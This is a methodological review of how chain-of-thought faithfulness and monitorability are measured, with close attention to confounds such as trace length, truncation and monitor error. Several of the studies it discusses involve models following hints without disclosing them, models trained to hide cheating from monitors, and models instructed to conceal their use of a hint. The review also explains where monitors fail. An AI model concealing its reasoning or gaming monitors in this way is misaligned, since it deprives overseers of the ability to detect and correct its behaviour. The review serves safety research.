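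*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) found a similar pattern in eleven models. All of them sometimes followed simple hints without saying so, at rates that varied about tenfold between models. All except Qwen3.5-122B rarely did this with complex hints. Models followed complex hints about half as often once the study excluded questions they couldn't solve on their own. Since those questions probably have longer traces, the choice of questions can change both trace length and the number of hints followed.

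Researchers shouldn't adjust for trace length here, because length is a mediator. Working out a complex hint makes the trace longer, and that work reveals the hint.

### Counting mentions over several samples

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a trace that doesn't mention the hint isn't necessarily unfaithful. The trace compresses the many simultaneous influences on a model's computation into a short text, so it may leave some out and still be accurate about what it includes. They also report that traces that don't mention the hint can still carry part of its effect on the answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes one way this might happen, in which the hint acts as a slight bias that builds up without being mentioned as the model reasons.

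If omissions come from compression, Zaman and Srivastava reason, some other traces for the same question should include the hint. They generated 128 responses per question and kept those that switched to the hinted answer. If *n* responses switched and *c* of these mention the hint, the chance that a random set of *k* contains at least one mention is

faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

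where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The reported score is the average over questions.

Suppose 10 responses switched and 2 of them mention the hint. For *k* = 1, the score is 1 − 8/10, or 0.20. For *k* = 5, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five contain no mention, so the score is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78.

Gemma-3-4B's score rose to nearly 0.9 at *k* = 16 with the professor hint, while two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. All three models' scores barely rose when answers were hidden in metadata or marked by black squares. Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, improved with all three kinds of hint.

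Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that the measure might pick out only the few faithful traces from a model that is usually unfaithful. They consider this unlikely, because scores rose steeply for one kind of hint and stayed nearly flat for the others. We don't find this convincing, because different starting rates would produce the same pattern, so the rise is compatible with compression but isn't evidence for it. On one set of science questions, Gemma-3-4B mentioned the professor in 17% of switched responses and the metadata in 0.4%. If every response had the same independent chance of a mention, the scores at *k* = 16 would be about 95% and 7%.

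The judge's mistakes also accumulate as *k* grows. When people checked 100 of its decisions, they agreed with only 5 of the 14 mentions it had reported (36%). It had wrongly found a mention in about one in ten of the traces without one. If errors are independent, a judge with that error rate would report at least one mention in more than 80% of sets of 16 traces that contain none. The judge can't have been this unreliable for every hint, because the metadata scores would have risen too, but its errors may have inflated the scores for the professor hint.

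In the abstract of the version published in July 2026, Zaman and Srivastava attribute much apparent unfaithfulness to "tight token limits". Their experiment didn't test this, because it increased the number of responses without raising the token limit for each. They had a good reason for this choice, since a model with a higher limit may still stop early, but the results don't show what a higher limit would do.

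Another objection is that, in practice, someone overseeing a model usually sees only the trace that led to the answer or action in question. In the example above, that trace mentions the hint 20% of the time, however high the score is at *k* = 5. An overseer could generate more traces, but would have to read them all and decide how much weight to give a single mention. The score at *k* = 1 therefore describes ordinary oversight, and scores at larger values of *k* describe what an investigation with repeated sampling might find.

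### When only a summary is available

For many newer models, researchers can't read the full trace. The 2026 replication of the Anthropic test covered thirty models, but providers supplied only summaries of the reasoning for the newest Claude models and every GPT and Gemini model it tested.

Summarizing a trace can also remove a mention of the hint. If a model mentions the hint in a share *m* of its traces, and the summary keeps that mention with probability *s*, the researcher will find it in a share *m* × *s* of the summaries. A measured rate of 40% could mean that the model mentions the hint 40% of the time and the summary always keeps it, or that the model mentions it 80% of the time and the summary drops half of the mentions. Researchers can't tell which is true without some full traces.

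The value of *s* may also vary with trace length. If summaries of long and short traces are about the same size, a brief mention of the hint is more likely to be left out when the trace is long. A hint discussed over many sentences is more likely to appear in the summary than one mentioned briefly.

This makes it hard to compare models. In the replication, GPT-5 mentioned hints fairly often, but the newer GPT-5.6 models rarely did. The newer models may be less likely to disclose hints, but a change in how OpenAI summarises traces could produce the same difference.

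Comparisons within one model are safer if its traces are summarized the same way in both conditions. All thirty models mentioned the hint more often when it was wrong than when it was right, by a median of 34 percentage points. Summaries could exaggerate this gap, because a wrong hint is more likely to lead to a long deliberation that the summary keeps. They can't be the only cause, since the gap also appeared in older Claude models and open models whose full traces the judge could read. Part of the gap came from models solving the problem themselves on the second try. When the replication excluded questions that a model had solved at least once without a hint, the median gap fell to 19 points.

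## Faithfulness tests that cut or alter the trace

Researchers can test faithfulness by changing the trace and checking whether the answer changes, rather than by planting a hint in the question. If a model gives the same answer after researchers remove half of its reasoning, that half may have had little effect on the answer. Accidental truncation by a token limit isn't the main concern in these tests because the cuts are deliberate, but trace length still affects the scores.

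### Early answering

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) described a test called early answering in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They had a model with 175 billion parameters reason step by step about questions from eight multiple-choice tests, and collected 100 traces per question. They cut each trace after every sentence, starting with an empty trace. After each cut, they asked the model for its single most likely answer and checked whether that answer matched the one it gave after the complete trace.

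If a trace cut early leads to the same answer as the full trace, the rest of the trace looks post-hoc, meaning the model wrote it after the answer was settled. Post-hoc reasoning isn't necessarily unfaithful, but there is less reason to trust it as an account of how the model reached its answer.

To summarise the results, take all the traces with *n* sentences and let *m*(*k*) be the share that give the matching answer after *k* sentences. Plot *m*(*k*) against *k*/*n*, the fraction of the trace the model has seen. The area over the curve, *A*<sub>*n*</sub>, is 1 minus the area under it. It is 0 if the answer always matches, even with no reasoning, and close to 1 if it matches only at the very end. The score for a whole test is a weighted average,

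*A* = Σ<sub>*n*</sub> *w*<sub>*n*</sub> *A*<sub>*n*</sub>

where *w*<sub>*n*</sub> is the share of traces that have *n* sentences. These are the results for five of the eight tests:

| Test | Area over the curve | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 68% | 71% |
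| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

The model relied on its reasoning far more for algebra than for easy science questions. Its reliance didn't closely follow how much reasoning helped, since LogiQA ranked second for reliance even though reasoning barely improved the model's accuracy on it.

### Fractions and steps give different verdicts

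For a single trace, the match is 0 until the model settles on an answer and 1 from then on, so the area over the curve is the fraction of the trace at which the model settles. Because the score uses this fraction, it depends on how much the model writes after that point.

| | Short trace | Long trace |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 4 steps | 20 steps |
| Answer settles after | Step 2 | Step 5 |
| Area over the curve | 0.50 | 0.25 |
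| Steps after the answer settles | 2 | 15 |

The long trace looks more post-hoc when measured by fraction, even though its answer depended on more steps of reasoning. The fraction is useful for estimating how much of a trace came after the decision, but it is a poor measure of how much reasoning the decision took. If the model added 16 sentences of checking to the short trace, the trace's score would fall from 0.50 to 0.10, although the reasoning that led to the answer would be the same.

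Because a test's overall score is an average over its traces, the mix of trace lengths also affects comparisons between tests. Suppose 4-step traces score 0.50 and 20-step traces score 0.25 on both of two tests. If 80% of the traces are 4-step on the first test and 20% on the second, with the rest 20-step, the overall scores are 0.45 and 0.30. The second test seems to produce less faithful reasoning only because more of its traces are long.

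This probably made little difference in 2023, because the traces averaged four sentences and 89% had between three and six. Current reasoning models' traces vary far more in length, but researchers still often report fractions. *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (2025), for example, measures the proportion of a trace a model needs before its answer stops changing.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the sentence that most increased a model's confidence in its answer. In gemma-4-26B, that sentence came 13% to 23% of the way through the trace, depending on the test, and in gpt-oss-20b it came 43% to 68% of the way through. Gemma may reach its answers sooner, or it may write more afterwards. The percentages alone can't distinguish these possibilities, but reporting the number of tokens before and after the sentence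 would.

The percentages also describe only some of the traces. Scalena and colleagues dropped questions the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and traces that raised its confidence by less than 0.5. That makes sense for finding where useful reasoning happens, but the results don't show how often reasoning is useful.

Steps are also an uneven measure of position, because a step can be a short sentence or a long calculation. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) deals with this by merging neighbouring blocks of text until the steps have a chosen average length. Longer traces then have more steps and more places to cut.

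The study then picks the earliest cut with the highest measured accuracy, which can favour long traces by chance because they have more cuts. Suppose a model is right 50% of the time at every cut, and the researcher samples ten answers per cut. The best of 5 cuts will have a measured accuracy of about 68% on average, and the best of 21 cuts about 79%. Stopping early makes no difference in this example, but it would appear to help, especially for the longer trace. Sampling new answers at the chosen cut would remove this bias.

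### Scores that track accuracy

Early answering is also a weak test because a model can give the same answer with and without reasoning if it already knows the answer. On ARC Easy, the model was 96% accurate both ways, so it must have given the same answer on at least 92% of questions, even if its errors never overlapped. A score near zero was therefore almost guaranteed, whatever the relationship between the trace and the answer.

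*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) examined a simpler score that Lanham and colleagues had used to compare models of different sizes. The score is the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without a trace, which is equivalent to early answering with a single cut before the first sentence. A higher share supposedly means less faithful reasoning. In Lanham and colleagues' study, a 13-billion-parameter model looked more faithful than both smaller and larger models on most tests.

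Some small models give the same answer with and without reasoning in a high share of cases simply because they favor one option, such as always picking A. To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues shuffled the answer options, measured how often the model still picked the same letter, and divided the original share of matching answers by that rate. They tested three families of open models.

Accuracy explained 2.5% of the variation in the score before the correction and 74% after it. The corrected score therefore largely measured how well the model did on the test, and a more capable model would look less faithful even if its traces were just as faithful.

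Difficulty is a confounder here too, because easy questions tend to have short traces and answers the model can produce without them. Feng and colleagues, who cut traces at several points, controlled for difficulty by splitting each question's traces into a shorter and a longer half and comparing the two.

### The answer after a cut is a new answer

Cutting a trace removes reasoning, but it also makes the model write its answer again, often after an unusual prompt. Feng and colleagues ended each shortened trace with "I have thought long enough. Now let me conclude: the final answer is". Scalena and colleagues inserted the marker that normally ends a model's thinking, followed by the start of a boxed answer. A model might answer differently after such a prompt even with the complete trace.

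The fix is to give the model the complete trace and make it answer in the same way. Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Does More Thinking Pay Off?*, did this in a study of programming. They stored traces from four reasoning models, cut them, and had Qwen3-32B write a program from what was left, with its own thinking turned off. They compared the result with programs the same model wrote from the full traces. These are the shares of problems solved on HumanEval Pro, a set of 164 programming problems:

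| Model that wrote the trace | Original answers | New answers, full trace | First half | First quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76.2% | 76.8% | 74.2% | 72.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 79.3% | 79.3% | 76.2% | 72.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.7% | 78.7% | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 76.8% | 77.4% | 75.8% | 74.0% |

Rewriting the answer from the full trace changed accuracy by at most 0.6 points on the two sets of programming problems and 1.0 point on a set of real software bugs. The baseline therefore made little difference to most comparisons, but the researchers had to run it to find that out.

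The choice of baseline did matter for R1-Distill-Llama-70B on the software bugs. New answers from the full trace fixed 6.8% of them, and new answers from half of each trace fixed 5.7%. This is the fair comparison, and the drop of 1.1 points is only about four bugs out of 328, which could easily be chance. The original answers fixed 5.8%, so using them as the baseline would suggest that the second half of the trace contributed nothing.

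In all twelve combinations of model and test, the new answers from full traces were at least as accurate as the originals. Accidental truncation may be part of the reason. Huang and colleagues recorded an empty answer if a model never finished its trace, and rewriting provides a second chance to get an answer from that trace. They don't report how many traces this affected.

Huang and colleagues conclude that half of each trace can be removed without a statistically significant loss. We think this may understate the second half's usefulness. In separate runs with thinking off and no trace, Qwen3-32B solved 71.1% of HumanEval Pro problems on average. With its own full traces it solved 76.8%, a gain of 5.7 points, and removing the second half of each trace erased 2.6 points of that gain. That loss is about four problems, far too few to be significant after the researchers corrected for running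 180 tests.

The study also measures whether the text is enough for Qwen3-32B to write a correct program. For the other three models' traces, this doesn't measure whether the model that wrote the trace depended on it.

### Matching the place of the cut

Comparing a cut trace with the full one shows the effect of cutting, but researchers often want to know whether a particular step matters. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares cuts at different places in the same trace. The researchers used a model's internal states to estimate the probability it gave to the correct answer at each step. They were interested in what they call confabulated steps, where the trace continues after this estimate has stopped changing.

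For each of 2,088 traces, they cut at one of these steps, at a step one or two places away, and at a random step. The same kind of prompt followed every cut, so the answering procedure and question difficulty were the same in all three conditions. Accuracy after the chosen cut was 7.8 points higher than after the random one, but only 2.8 points higher than after the nearby one.

Most of the apparent effect therefore depended on the choice of comparison. A random cut can fall early in the trace, before the model has done much of its reasoning, whereas a nearby cut leaves almost the same amount of reasoning. Comparing with the nearby cut gives much better evidence about the step itself.

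Even the 2.8 points may be too high. When a trace had several confabulated steps, Li and colleagues chose the one where the correct answer had the highest estimated probability, so a cut there should do well even if the surrounding text is useful. The advantage over a nearby cut was 8.0 points on a set of logical deduction problems but about zero on MATH-500. On PrOntoQA, another logic test, the chosen cut did 4.5 points worse, though that could be chance.

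In a second experiment, Li and colleagues kept the trace the same length by replacing one step with equally long text from another question's trace. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points when they replaced a confabulated step, compared with 2.0 points for a nearby step and 2.1 for a random one. This supports their view that the confabulated steps matter less. But replacing any single step did little harm, perhaps because the rest of the trace still contained the necessary information, including the answer.

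### The closing answer statement

Many traces and worked solutions end with a sentence like "The answer is 24". A model that reads such a solution can copy the answer without following the reasoning. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) tested how much this copying affects corruption studies, which introduce errors into part of a trace and measure the loss of accuracy.

Garcia gave Qwen2.5-3B worked solutions to 100 GSM8K problems and corrupted the first, middle or last third of each by changing numbers and swapping arithmetic operations. With intact solutions, the model was 97% accurate. Errors in the first or middle third made almost no difference, but errors in the last third reduced accuracy to 21%. These results could be read as evidence that the important reasoning happens at the end.

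Garcia then removed only the closing answer statement and repeated the test on 300 problems. Accuracy was 96% with the rest of the solution intact and 92% with errors in the last third. The loss from corrupting the last third fell from 76 points to 4, so the original result mostly reflected where the answer was written. The largest loss, about 6 points, now came from corrupting the middle third.

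Another experiment varied the reasoning and the closing statement separately. These are the shares of correct answers from Qwen2.5-3B, with 300 problems in each condition:

| | Correct closing statement | Wrong closing statement |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Wrong reasoning | 95% | 2% |

Garcia emphasises that a correct closing statement almost makes up for wrong reasoning. The right-hand column shows that correct reasoning also helps, raising accuracy by 38 points when the closing statement was wrong.

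The effect depends on the model. Given correct reasoning and a wrong closing statement, Qwen2.5-7B gave the wrong answer on all 200 problems, while Qwen2.5-32B did so on 1 of 100. The solutions were short and mostly supplied by the researcher. A long trace from a reasoning model may mention the answer many times before the end, so deleting the last sentence wouldn't remove the answer.

Removing the statement can cause other problems. When Garcia replaced it with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation.", Qwen2.5-7B put a minus sign in front of 94 of 100 answers, and its accuracy was 6%. A more neutral sentence raised accuracy to 27%, still well below the 61% it scored with the original solutions. Researchers should therefore compare results on corrupted text with results on uncorrupted text in the same format.

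Corruption and early-answering tests can also lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. Garcia let Qwen2.5-3B write its own solutions to 200 problems and asked for an answer after each step. The model was right 1.5% of the time before any reasoning, 14% after two steps, 27% after three and 56% after the full solution. It needed its reasoning to work out the answer, even though it largely ignored errors in the reasoning when given a finished solution that included the answer.

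The closing statement affects early answering as well. Lanham and colleagues report that their model almost always stated its answer in the last steps of the trace. On AQuA, the answers from truncated traces rarely matched the full-trace answer before the final two sentences. Those sentences may have contained the decisive calculation or just the answer, and removing the closing statement would help tell which. This problem affects their test with added mistakes less, because the model rewrote everything after the mistake, including the closing statement.

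Researchers can also check whether the answer already appears in the text left after a cut. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) did this on MGSM, a set of school-level maths problems in several languages. Most of the accuracy gains from the early and middle parts of the trace came before the correct answer had appeared in the text, so in those cases the models can't have copied it from the trace.

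### Removing one step at a time

A related test deletes a single step, leaves the others in place, and measures how much the probability of the original answer changes. The score is the average change over all *T* steps:

*S* = (1/*T*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*P*(answer | full trace) − *P*(answer | trace without step *i*)|

A high score supposedly means that the answer depends on the stated reasoning, and so that the trace is faithful.

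Averaging the effect of deleting each step can make long traces look less faithful. Suppose deleting one step lowers the probability of the answer by 0.8 and deleting any other step changes nothing. The average is 0.8/4 = 0.20 for a trace of 4 steps and 0.8/20 = 0.04 for a trace of 20. Long traces are also more likely to repeat an important result, in which case deleting one copy does little. Reporting the largest change alongside the average would help with the effect of averaging but not with repetition. The largest change also tends to rise with length, because it is the maximum over more steps.

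Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, checked this score and several others against human judgments in FaithCoT-Bench, a collection of traces that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. They used AUROC to measure how well each score identified the unfaithful traces. These are the results for 633 traces from two open models:

| Signal of unfaithfulness | AUROC |
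|---|---|
| Low step-removal score, as intended | 0.349 |
| High step-removal score | 0.651 |
| More steps the checker finds unsupported | 0.569 |
| More steps | 0.575 |
| Wrong final answer | 0.696 |

The step-removal score did worse than guessing, usually rating unfaithful traces as more faithful than faithful ones. A wrong answer alone was a better sign of an unfaithful trace than any other signal in the table. In this collection, 69% of the unfaithful traces had wrong answers, though only about 52% did under an earlier version of the labels.

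Length does not explain why unfaithful traces scored higher on the step-removal test, which is meant to give them lower scores. They had somewhat more steps, so they would have scored lower if averaging over steps had been the main influence. Instead, the score rose slightly with the number of steps (rank correlation 0.20). Among traces with correct answers, a high score still predicted unfaithfulness after adjusting for length, with the AUROC falling only from 0.667 to 0.643.

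Angdembay and colleagues offer a different explanation. A model that has really solved a problem can often recover the answer when one step is missing, so its faithful trace gets a low score. A trace written to justify an answer the model couldn't have reached unaided may no longer lead to that answer if any step is missing, so it gets a high score. The average scores fit this explanation. Among traces with correct answers, faithful ones averaged 0.230 and unfaithful ones 0.405. Among traces with wrong answers, the averages were nearly equal, at 0.371 and 0.397.

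They found the same reversal in traces from a hint test, but this is weaker support than it seems. The faithful traces came from problems the models had solved without help, and the unfaithful ones from problems they had at first got wrong. The models would have recovered from a missing step more easily on problems they could already solve, whether or not the traces were faithful. As with the scores Bentham and colleagues studied, faithfulness is hard to separate from whether the model could already answer the question.

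Length does explain another signal in the audit, the number of unsupported steps in a trace. To find these, the researchers used a smaller language model to check whether each step followed from the question and the steps before it. Among 789 traces with correct answers, the number of unsupported steps had an AUROC of 0.622, and the total number of steps had an AUROC of 0.620. The two counts were almost interchangeable, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.89. When the researchers divided the number of unsupported steps by the total, the AUROC fell to 0.528, which is indistinguishable from guessing.

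## Monitoring studies and the length of the trace

In most monitoring studies, a second language model, called the monitor, reads the trace and flags responses that have a particular property, such as cheating on a task or relying on a hint. The monitor only needs to be able to detect the property from the trace, so the trace doesn't have to be a faithful account of the first model's reasoning.

Several of these studies report that longer traces are easier to monitor, which matters because developers want shorter traces to save money. But long and short traces also tend to differ in other ways, and length affects both how much a monitor detects and how often it raises false alarms.

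### Eight ways to change how much a model writes

In *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-4B multiple-choice questions with a cue that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion. They tested eight methods of changing how the model reasons, four meant to make it more concise and four meant to encourage more reflection and exploration. The model tended to mention the cue more often under methods with longer average output (*r* = 0.629).

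Eight methods are too few to measure a correlation precisely. The standard calculation converts *r* to

*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)]

which is 0.740 here, with a standard error of 1/√(8 − 3), or 0.447. The 95% interval for *z* runs from −0.137 to 1.616, and converting back gives −0.14 to 0.92 for *r*. The true correlation could therefore be slightly negative or nearly perfect. Counting the unmodified model as a ninth point would narrow the interval only to between −0.06 and 0.91, if *r* stayed the same. Plotting each type of cue separately would add points but not methods.

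The methods also change more than length:

| Method | What it does | What else could affect mentions |
|---|---|---|
| NoThinking | Inserts a sentence saying that thinking is finished | Almost no trace is left to contain a mention |
| Chain-of-Draft | Asks for minimal notes at each step | The notes may be little more than calculations |
| O1-Pruned | Trains the model on its shortest correct GSM8K solutions | The training problems contain no cues |
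| TALE-EP | States a token budget for each question | The prompt asks for economy |
| Self-Consistency | Generates several traces and takes a majority vote | The extra text comes from separate attempts |
| Self-Refine | Has the model review and revise its solution | The model looks for faults in its own work |
| ThinkIntervent, short and long | Has the model write a plan first, with a budget of 512 or 4,096 tokens | The plan may change how the model treats the cue |

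Self-Refine, for instance, might lead a model to identify its reliance on the cue even if the review were short. Adding a cue to the prompt also shortened the average output of Qwen3-4B and two other small models, perhaps because a model that accepts the suggested answer needs less reasoning. Truncation could matter too, but the paper gives no truncation rates for the eight methods.

Yang and colleagues report that longer output also went with less "scheming" (*r* = −0.630), their term for following a cue without saying so. This isn't separate evidence, because they calculate scheming as the share of responses that don't mention the cue, multiplied by the share that switch to the cued answer. Suppose 20 of 100 responses switch and 20 mention the cue. The formula gives 0.8 × 0.2, or 16% scheming, but the real rate would be 0% if the same 20 responses did both and 20% if none of the switched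 responses mentioned the cue.

Their measure of missed misbehaviour has the same flaw. It multiplies the share of responses that switch by the share of all responses that the monitor doesn't flag, so a monitor that flagged the same share of responses at random would get the same score.

The study gives developers a reason to check whether a method that shortens reasoning also reduces disclosure. It can't show whether the missing tokens or something else about the method causes the reduction.

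### Missed cases and false flags

A monitor can miss the behaviour it is meant to detect, or flag a response that doesn't contain it. Sensitivity is the share of responses with the behaviour that the monitor flags. Specificity is the share of responses without the behaviour that it leaves unflagged. If a model cheats in 100 of 1,000 responses, and the monitor flags 80 of those 100 and 90 of the other 900, the monitor's sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 90%.

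*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, multiplies the two, which gives 0.72 in this example. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags half of all responses at random scores 0.25. The product doesn't change just because cheating becomes more or less common, so researchers can use it to compare models that cheat at different rates. By contrast, the share of flags that are correct, here 80 of 170, would fall if the model cheated less.

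The product can still change with length. Suppose each 1,000 tokens of an honest trace carry an independent 1% chance of a false flag. The monitor will then flag an honest 10,000-token trace 9.6% of the time (1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>). Suppose also that the monitor has a 10% chance of catching cheating in each 1,000 tokens of a trace that contains it.

| Trace length, tokens | Sensitivity | Specificity | Product |
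|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 99% | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 65% | 90% | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 88% | 82% | 0.72 |
| 50,000 | 99% | 61% | 0.60 |
| 100,000 | 100% | 37% | 0.37 |

The monitor reads each 1,000 tokens equally well in every row, yet the score rises and then falls as traces get longer. Length would therefore appear to help monitoring in a study of short traces and hurt it in a study of very long ones.

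Real flags aren't independent in this way, since a monitor judges the whole trace, but a longer trace gives it more to misread. Yang and colleagues describe a model that found an answer in the question's metadata, disagreed with it and kept its own. The monitor flagged the response for relying on the metadata. In another case, the monitor reported "circular thinking" when the model was only reconsidering its steps.

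Length can also make a useless monitor look informative. If traces with cheating run to 20,000 tokens and honest ones to 2,000, a monitor that flags 1% of 1,000-token passages at random will flag at least one passage in 18% of the cheating traces and 2% of the honest ones.

### How OpenAI's tests treat length

Guan and colleagues use three types of test:

- **Intervention tests** change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the answer.
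- **Process tests** use mathematics and physics problems with only a few known routes to the solution. When the model answers correctly, the monitor looks for one of those routes in the trace.
- **Outcome-property tests** use tasks where the result reveals the behaviour. If a programming task is impossible and the model's code passes all the checks anyway, the model must have cheated.

In process tests, a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model took a wrong route, because it may have made an arithmetic error. Guan and colleagues therefore have no clear negative cases, so they set specificity to 1. Longer traces can raise the score by giving the monitor more evidence, but any extra false flags won't lower it.

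Intervention tests have a different problem, which is that researchers can't tell which individual answers the hint caused. Suppose a model picks the hinted option 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint must have caused at least 60 of every 85 hinted answers, or 71%. Guan and colleagues give the monitor full marks for sensitivity if it flags at least 71% of the hinted answers. A monitor that flags 64 of the 85 therefore gets full marks, although its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 65% to 100%. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) derives upper and lower bounds for this kind of sensitivity.

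Guan and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor and found that monitorability generally rose with trace length as they increased the models' reasoning effort. They also found that a smaller model at high effort could match the abilities of a larger one at low effort and be easier to monitor, though it needed more compute.

Changing the effort setting is a better experiment than comparing Yang's eight methods, because the model and the original set of questions stay the same. But the intervention score includes only questions on which the model chose the hinted option more often with the hint than without it, and more effort may change which questions those are. If more effort lets the model solve the easier questions, the model may follow the hint only on the harder ones.

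Some questions also enter the score by chance. Suppose a hint has no effect, the model is guessing among four options, and each question gets four responses with the hint and four without. On about 34% of questions, the model will still choose the hinted option more often when the hint is present. If the model knows the answer and picks the hinted option only 1% of the time, this happens on about 4% of questions. A monitor that flags none of these responses is correct, because the hint had no effect, but it gets a sensitivity of zero on those questions. Hard questions, which tend to have long traces, can therefore look harder to monitor even if the traces omit nothing. When Guan and colleagues released many of their tests in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), they added a filter to reduce the effect of these chance cases.

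### When the monitor runs out of room

Monitors also have token limits, and long traces are the most likely to exceed them. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, asked their monitor to write an analysis and end with "Yes" or "No", and they counted any verdict other than "Yes" as no flag. Under this rule, a monitor that ran out of tokens during its analysis would be recorded as not flagging the trace.

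In this invented example, the monitor fails to reach a verdict on 30% of responses, and these are otherwise typical of the rest:

| Treatment of missing verdicts | Sensitivity | Specificity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verdicts missing | 80% | 90% | 0.72 |
| Count as no flag | 56% | 93% | 0.52 |
| Count as a flag | 86% | 63% | 0.54 |

If more of the monitor's verdicts are missing for long traces, either rule can make length look harmful even when the traces contain plenty of evidence. A monitor may also run out of tokens mid-answer, and software may then extract the wrong verdict from the unfinished text, as can happen with judges comparing candidates.

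Researchers may instead shorten the trace before the monitor reads it. At the rates in the earlier table, a monitor that saw only the first 5,000 tokens of a 20,000-token trace would have a sensitivity of 41% instead of 88%, and a specificity of 95% instead of 82%. The actual loss of sensitivity would depend on where the evidence was in the trace. For instance, a model that tries to do a task honestly and then gives up may not mention cheating until near the end.

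### Is length the cause?

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, changes both trace length and monitorability. Guan and colleagues tracked two large OpenAI training runs and found that monitorability mostly rose and fell with the number of thinking tokens. This is consistent with the idea that longer traces are easier to monitor, although training changes much else at the same time.

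Another of their experiments better separates monitorability from trace length. To check that their tests could detect a loss of monitorability, they trained a model with a reward for traces that made its later actions hard to predict. Monitorability first fell as the traces became much shorter, but it kept falling after their length stabilised, so length can't have been the only cause.

Xiong and colleagues got a result that seems to contradict the usual pattern. They trained a small DeepSeek model on mathematics problems with three different token limits, then tested its monitorability on several subjects. These are the average scores, again based on the product of sensitivity and specificity:

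| Token limit in training | Monitorability |
|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.36 |
| 6,144 | 0.34 |
| 8,192 | 0.29 |

The researchers suggest that a higher limit encourages rambling traces that are harder to monitor. But a trace can be shorter than the limit, and the paper doesn't report how long the test traces were in this comparison. It also reports no repeated training runs at each limit, so some of the difference could be chance.

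Truncation is another possible explanation. All the monitorability tests had a limit of 8,192 tokens, and the paper gives no truncation rates. A response that ran out of tokens before answering would count as not following the hint. If the model had already written in its trace that it would use the hint, a flag from the monitor would count as a false positive. A model trained to use more tokens could get a lower score because it finished fewer responses.

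Xiong and colleagues also found lower monitorability on harder tests. They suggest that models use hints without explaining them when a problem is too hard for them. Models are also more likely to follow a hint by chance when they are unsure, which could produce some of the same pattern. Either way, difficulty could hide a benefit of longer traces, because hard problems tend to produce long traces.

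Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, explain why length alone isn't enough. Let *X* be the prompt, *Z* the trace and *Y* the property the monitor is looking for. The conditional mutual information *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) measures how much the trace reveals about the property beyond what the prompt already does. An ideal monitor that reads the trace can beat an ideal monitor that reads only the prompt by at most

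√(2 *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*))

in accuracy. If the trace carries 0.02 units of information (in nats, which use natural logarithms), the gain is at most 20 percentage points. If it carries none, there is no gain, however long the trace is.

An ideal monitor would ignore irrelevant text, so a longer trace couldn't hurt it. Real monitors fall short, in this account, because they may misunderstand what the trace implies about the model's output or misjudge whether that output has the property being monitored. Extra text could make either mistake more likely, so a longer trace can contain more information and still get a lower score.

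Anwar and colleagues also measured response length while training two sizes of Qwen model on programming tasks, and it was a poor guide to how much a trace revealed. At both sizes, the longest responses came from models that had learned to hide their cheating from the monitor. A reward meant to tie the trace more closely to the output produced the shortest responses in the smaller model and much longer ones in the larger.

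Looped models pass each token through the same layers several times, so researchers can change how much a model computes without asking it to write more. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) ran two small Ouro models from ByteDance with four, six and eight loops. They used eight sets of tasks with hints or other deciding information in the prompt, and scored each number of loops on the same questions, counting only sensitivity.

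Monitorability fell on three of the eight tasks when the prompt told the model to hide its use of the hint. These are the results for the smaller model under one such prompt:

| Task | Score, four loops | Score, eight loops | Average tokens, four loops | Average tokens, eight loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% | 10,276 | 10,592 |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% | 7,082 | 7,432 |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% | 7,693 | 8,033 |

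The scores fell even though average trace length rose by 3% to 5%, which is good evidence that shorter traces did not cause the drop. The extra loops may have let the model do more without writing it down, or may have made it better at following the instruction to hide the hint.

The score uses only correct responses, but the length averages appear to cover all responses. About half of the smaller model's logic responses were wrong, and some of those may have run to the 16,384-token limit, so its correct responses could have become shorter even as the overall average rose. The larger model's average length on the logic task, by contrast, fell by 16%.

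Across 32 comparisons, Wang and colleagues found no significant correlation between the change in length and the change in score (ρ = 0.248, *p* = 0.172). That doesn't rule out an effect of length, because length barely changed in many of the comparisons, and the 95% interval for the correlation would run from about −0.11 to 0.55 even if the comparisons were independent.

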